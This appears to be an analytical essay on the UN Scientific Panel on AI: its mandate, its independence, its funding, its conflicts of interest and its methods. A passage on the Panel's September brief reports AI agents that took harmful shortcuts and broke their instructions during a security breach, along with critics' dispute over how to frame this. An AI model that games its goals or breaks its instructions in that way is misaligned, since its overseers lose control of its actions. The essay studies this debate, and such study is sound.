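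Bengio's position was awkward. In June he had defended the rule that the Panel makes no recommendations, and three months later he recommended a policy to the Security Council. He spoke in the first person and did not mention the Panel, so he can reasonably say that he was speaking for himself. But journalists introduced him as its co-chair, and some diplomats probably took the speech as the Panel's view. The other 39 members had no vote on licensing, and some may disagree with it.

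The Panel's mandate evidently does not keep its members out of policy debates. Bengio could use the attention his position brings, but any loss of trust affects the whole Panel. That loss may be greatest with the government that already suspected the Panel would lead to regulation.

### The American objection to the Panel

The General Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia were among those in favour. The other 72 member states did not vote.

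The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, the Inquirer reported, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The Panel cannot dictate anything, so the objection is stronger as a warning about what scientific assessment can lead to. An agreed account of the risks can become the basis for common standards, which can then become rules that American companies have to follow. Kratsios made this argument in September, when he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", on the same day that Bengio called for licences.

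In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, also proposed an alternative in which free-market economies would form partnerships that treat AI mainly as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). These partnerships would leave out China and many of the developing countries that most want the Panel's help.

The United States could not stop the appointments in the General Assembly, but it can veto any binding decision in the Security Council. Scientists have therefore made their largest gains in areas where governments commit themselves to little.

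### What the Panel may not do

The Panel cannot make rules, inspect companies or penalise anyone, so where developers withhold information, it can only report the gap.

The Panel's remit also excludes military AI, which is much of what the Security Council cares about. Most of Zeng's advice in 2023, on weapons and nuclear decisions, would have been outside that remit. A case that Borenstein and Peltz reported during the September 2026 meeting would be outside it too. According to Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, a Russian drone had apparently chosen a target by itself in August and killed three Ukrainians. The Panel cannot give governments a scientific assessment of such weapons, although their leaders spent much of that week warning about them.

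The UN addresses military AI through separate General Assembly processes. The Panel can also study dangers that begin with civilian systems, as it did in its thematic brief on losing control of AI agents. But an AI system that helps write software can also help attack a power grid, and the exclusion of military AI means the Panel can cover only part of such a subject.

### Why advice does not lead to decisions

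A more detailed explanation comes from the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, which New York University published two weeks before the September 2026 meeting. It compares the Council's powers, subsidiary bodies and agenda with the ways people use AI in military operations, in cyberattacks and information manipulation, and in peace work. It concludes that the Council knows about the risks and opportunities but is "institutionally unwired" to deal with them. It identifies five gaps:

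- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- It has not worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the finding that allows it to impose binding measures.
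- It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

Zeng's working group would have filled the first gap. Three years later, the Center found that the permanent members still lacked the consensus to create a dedicated body. It recommends using existing tools better, for example through regular briefings on AI and closer attention to AI in discussions of particular conflicts. That would give scientists more invitations and perhaps more continuity, but they would still have no part in the decision.

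The fourth gap matters more for the advice's influence. The Council designed its procedures for attacks by identifiable actors, usually states. If a private company's AI agent breaks into a government's computers without anyone ordering it to, scientists can explain what the agent did. The members, however, first have to agree that the break-in is a threat to peace.

The Center's argument is about how the Council is organised, but disagreement among governments may matter more. Even with its own scientific staff, the Council could not adopt Bengio's licensing plan while the United States opposed it, because the United States has a veto. After the September 2025 debate, the Stimson Center, a think tank, put more weight on speed, arguing that AI evolves faster than diplomats can reach consensus. Better briefings might help them agree sooner.

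### The supporters' reply

Supporters answer that briefings are meant to set the agenda. The Center on International Cooperation counts 128 statements that mentioned AI among the 194 in the General Assembly's 2026 debate. Only five delegations had raised it in the September 2022 debate, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The technology itself and the incidents of 2026 probably explain most of the rise. Scientists may have had more effect on which AI issues governments discuss, such as loss of control, which was the focus of a whole Council meeting by 2026.

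Supporters point out that the IPCC cannot bind governments either. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention two years later. A scientific body can matter a great deal without the power to make rules if governments want a shared account of the facts to negotiate from.

The comparison with the IPCC is fair as far as the Panel's powers go, but the IPCC's early influence depended on governments that had decided to negotiate a treaty. On AI, governments have so far agreed only to an annual discussion, and the United States, the leading country in AI, opposes anything more.

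Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". At the Council's first meeting, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Scientists would have to supply that evidence, and the Panel gives them a recognised way to do so, but governments would still decide whether it was credible enough to act on.

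## The dispute over the Panel's independence and methods

Governments are more likely to accept the Panel's evidence if they trust the people who assembled it. The Panel's critics, several of whom want a UN panel to succeed, worry that governments, companies, donors or UN officials could influence its members. They also worry that readers cannot see how the Panel reaches its conclusions.

### Governments

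Governments disagreed during the negotiations about how much say they should have, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so this is a participant's account.

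The developing countries had a practical reason for their position, since a country with few well-known AI researchers may do badly when a UN office judges candidates on expertise. A right to nominate would give such a country more control over who speaks for its region.

The richer countries got most of what they wanted. The Secretary-General had to consider governments' nominations but could reject them, and no committee of governments supervises the Panel. The members also gained some independence from the Secretary-General. A draft that the International Chamber of Commerce commented on (ICC, 2025) would have let him appoint the co-chairs, but the final resolution lets the members elect them.

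After the first report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden asked whether governments could filter what the Panel publishes, and pointed out that the Panel does not control the political calendar it works to (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The first concern has a fairly good answer, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that its members had full discretion over the text and that no government had to approve it. The second is harder to dismiss, because the members had to finish in time for the Global Dialogue and have offered to take on tasks that governments set. Governments can therefore influence what the Panel studies and when it reports, even if they can't change its findings.

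A drawback of keeping governments out is that the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules meant to restrain them. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke writes that the resolution on the Panel left open who would write such rules because governments could not agree on them.

### Companies and donors

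Governments agreed much more easily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. But four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. Oweke doubts that the Panel can shield them from their employers' influence, and notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

The case for including people from industry is that companies build the most advanced systems and know things about them that outsiders don't. Before the resolution passed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested separate advisory councils for companies and civil society, and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group, to draw on companies' knowledge while limiting their influence. Governments settled for the limit of two members per employer.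 Four people cannot push a text through a panel of 40, but they may be able to soften one that everyone has to negotiate.

The Panel also depends on donations. In its report, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues objected that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind support. They found it awkward that a panel which warns about concentrated power relies on three rich countries and a private fund, but added that this is not evidence of capture. Nationals of all three donor countries sit on the Panel, but this means little because nationals of 34 countries not listed as donors in the report do too.

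In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the newspaper raised the matter.

Such ties are a good reason to demand disclosure, and sometimes to keep a member away from a subject, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a finding. Evidence of that would be more specific, such as a conclusion that members weakened after a donor objected. Four days before the article appeared, the Panel had published a brief about a security failure during an OpenAI evaluation, which is hard to see as favouring OpenAI. However, funding can also affect which problems researchers consider urgent, and a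 reader cannot detect that from the text.

#### What members must disclose

Members have two formal obligations. As "experts on mission", a legal status for people who do temporary work for the UN, they have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They must also disclose their interests, a duty meant to cover salaries, shareholdings and research grants, which can affect someone's judgement without any instruction.

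*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. The public cannot check how well this worked or tell who has recused themselves from which subjects. The Panel's July report contained no individual declarations, and the UN says that members must disclose their interests but does not promise to publish the disclosures.

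Other scientific bodies vary in how open they are. Tucker and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Confidential declarations would not make the Panel unusual. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to follow the most open model because it acknowledges the risks of concentrated power in its own report. They also want a standing committee with rules on recusal, since publishing a conflict of interest does not manage it.

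#### Bengio's other positions

Kahl writes mainly about Bengio, who holds several public roles at once. In 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without a competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. It was for researchers and writers to support the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chaired. He also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on making AI behave as intended. One of its 60 projects is his own, at his non-profit LawZero, with a grant of up to £697,756.

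The British government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund. The government did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing and praises the UN's handling of declarations. He is concerned that each institution checks its own appointment while nobody examines how the roles interact.

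Panel members' relevant interests are intellectual as well as financial. Bengio researches how to keep AI under control, and a finding that current methods are inadequate supports the case for funding such research. Most scientists who assess their own field have an interest of this kind, and excluding them all would leave few people competent to do the work. It is more practical to publish these interests and have members with other priorities help decide what to emphasise.

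### The UN secretariat

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, and that some give governments advice that serves the agencies' own interests. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to let ODET run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on a working group of the many UN bodies that deal with AI.

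ODET ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. Tucker and colleagues consider this a problem because ODET has its own policy goals, and they want a firewall between its staff and the scientific work. The UN replies that the secretariat does not direct the science. But by its own description, the secretariat can provide "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it, which is more than Oweke says governments intended.

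The best safeguard is the rule that the three people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on substance. But they must still share what they produce with the rest of the secretariat, so ODET's staff can see drafts. The report also states the rule only for those three, not for the nine rapporteurs from UN agencies. None of this shows that officials changed the text. The Panel could easily settle the matter by extending the rule to the rapporteurs and explaining what they do.

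### How the Panel reaches its conclusions

The members describe their mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, but the report addresses their own agreement only in a short disclaimer. According to the disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus", no member has to endorse every point, and agreement is "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous").

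Tucker and colleagues argue that this hides disagreement among members, which is what governments most need to see. They expect disagreement in a group of 40 people from different disciplines and regions, and do not regard it as a defect. The procedure agreed in Madrid made disagreement hard to express, because a member could decline to support the whole text but had no obvious way to dissent from one finding. A reader who learns that nobody dissented still doesn't know whether three members or thirty doubted a particular claim.

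The report does list areas where the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions, and it presents conflicting studies on employment. The September brief also acknowledges that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely. Governments can learn from these passages that the evidence or the wider field is divided, but not where the Panel's own members stand or why.

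#### Evidence from developers

The second complaint concerns the Panel's sources. The Panel warns that companies run many of the safety tests on their own models, but it also relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. For example, according to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a personal blog post, the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities bases its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model on two of the company's own pages and a post by a participant in its Glasswing security project.

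The Panel often has little choice but to rely on developers' evidence, because outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released. Some of the evidence that Tucker and colleagues call "developer-adjacent" is also more independent than that phrase suggests. For example, work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, contributed to the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The criticism is still sound where a company is the only source. The Panel could label such claims so that ministries know nobody else has checked them.

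#### The choice of priorities

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report puts so much more weight on frontier AI and catastrophic risk than on the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but without an account of how the Panel ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement or just who sits on the Panel.

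This point about method seems right, though the report covers more than catastrophe, and much of it concerns health, education, work, languages and children. The members say they focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks but don't explain how they identified them.

The same critics think the Panel undervalues existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear that calling current governance inadequate will encourage governments to improvise. They cite June 2026, when an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. The directive came before the report, so it illustrates the danger but does not show that the Panel contributed to it. The Panel also has a reasonable defence, since it says there is little evidence that any governance instrument works. It calls for a mixture of binding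 law and voluntary measures, which leaves plenty of room for the rules these critics favour.

#### Five proposals

The critics end with five proposals. They say that the Panel could carry out the first three itself and that the other two need action by governments and the UN Secretariat.

| Proposal | What it would involve | What the Panel or the UN already does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a method | Explain how members assess evidence, choose priorities and settle disagreements | Outlines the drafting process |
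| 2. Open up deliberations | Publish meeting summaries, evidence submissions and replies to experts' comments | Reports the number of meetings |
| 3. Show disagreement | Present competing views, with standard terms for confidence | Lists gaps in the evidence |
| 4. Manage interests and funding | Publish declarations and donors' conditions, and set up a conflicts committee | Requires disclosure and names donors |
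| 5. Separate the Panel structurally | Pool donations and build a firewall between the science and the secretariat | Makes drafting staff answer to the Panel on substance |

The first and third would take little effort and would help readers most. The second is riskier because a member who works for a company, or lives under a government that punishes dissent, may speak less freely if the UN publishes records of who argued what. Summaries that leave out names would avoid most of that problem.

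### Responsibility and power

Other critics object to how the Panel describes AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the Panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also left those words out, though it described AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", learning from experience, and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

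Salvaggio argues that policies based on this definition will overlook the people who build AI. He also thinks the definition reflects Bengio's concern with systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect, and that warnings about such systems help companies by making their products sound powerful.

The wording is open to this criticism, but its effect is probably small. Computer scientists routinely talk about machines "learning from experience" without implying anything about responsibility. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the same report states that decisions about design and deployment are the main cause of harm. The omission would matter more if legislators copied the definition into a law, because a court might then use it to decide who is liable.

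#### The brief on AI agents

The argument about responsibility sharpened after the September brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the Panel had chosen this incident for its first brief and why it treated the breach as a problem peculiar to AI agents. They argue that the harmful shortcuts were not a system failure but the logical result of developers giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few limits. They would rather hold the company liable than look for a technical fix.

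They also object to language that treats agents like people. The Panel says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from corporate choices. But elsewhere the brief compares agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology, and describes agents as willingly making a sacrifice for their group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the agents' text only shows what output is plausible given the training data and the context.

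Their criticism of the language is stronger than their conclusion. An agent's written reasoning can help people predict what it will do, whether or not anything like a human mind produced it. The two explanations can also both be true, since a company can be negligent in testing a system that has learned to break its instructions. Liability would give the company a reason to be careful, but engineers would still have to work out how to train a safer agent. The Panel does discuss liability and insurance. It says that courts would struggle to establish causation and reasonable care, and that some losses may be too large for one firm to cover.

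#### Remedies for concentrated power

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) agrees with the Panel that a few companies and countries control AI, but argues that spreading AI quickly would deepen the problem. A country can build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A global AI fund would have the same weakness if large companies supplied its computing power and training. McNeil faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control.

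The Panel's mandate rules out such recommendations. That defence would be more convincing if the Panel were equally neutral about other policies, and McNeil treats the fund as the Panel's own proposed response. The report does describe one way to reduce dependence, which is to adapt open models that anyone can download and modify. Developers in poorer countries have done this for agriculture and medical imaging. They still need chips to run the models, so this answers only part of McNeil's objection.

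### Comparison with the IPCC and the *International AI Safety Report*

Many of these disputes are about what governments gave up when they chose a small, fast panel. The table compares the Panel with the IPCC and the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned. According to Kahl, Bengio's last documented term as chair of the report ended in March 2026.

| | The Panel | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* |
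|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments nominate authors and an elected bureau selects them | Britain appointed the chair, who had authority over the choice of writers and senior advisers |
| Approval of the text | Members | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers |
| Length of cycle | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years | About one year |
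| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose interests to the UN | Experts disclose interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews them | Britain assessed conflicts in the Mila contract but did not release the assessment |
| Disagreement | A member can decline to support the report | Authors describe differing views and rate their confidence | Authors describe differing views |

The IPCC's six-year timetable would not work for AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it would double about ten times in that period, and the report would describe systems no longer in use. The Panel produced a broad assessment within four months of its first meeting and a brief on the Hugging Face breach within weeks.

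The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave up a good deal of review to publish its first report quickly. IPCC drafts go through several rounds of comments from experts and governments. The Panel describes its report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation was to come after publication. The reference list shows signs of haste. It includes several papers twice, and two entries on healthcare in African languages have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong. These slips don't undermine the main findings, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

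Thematic briefs receive even less scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke, and the Panel released its first one before editing was complete. The accompanying press release stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a sweeping claim for a study of one incident, and outside reviewers might have asked for a narrower one. Early warnings are useful even when rough, but the Panel should state how much checking each publication has had.

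The Panel also lacks the political commitment that slow approval creates. Governments accept IPCC summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown a summary later. No government approved the Panel's report, so any government can ignore it without contradicting itself.

#### Whether the two AI reports duplicate each other

The UN says the Panel fills a gap left by existing bodies, and contrasts it with "one-off reports". That label does not fit the *International AI Safety Report*, which has appeared more than once. The Panel's work overlaps heavily with that report on what advanced AI can do, how it might cause catastrophes and the limits of testing it. The Panel also cites the report and shares its central idea, the evidence dilemma.

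There is much less duplication outside those subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also covers its benefits, specialised systems for medicine and farming, and AI's effects on languages and children. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, which may matter more to a government that distrusts a project Britain started.

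Bengio has led both assessments, and one draws on the other. A government that finds the same warning about catastrophic risk in both therefore has less independent confirmation than it may think.
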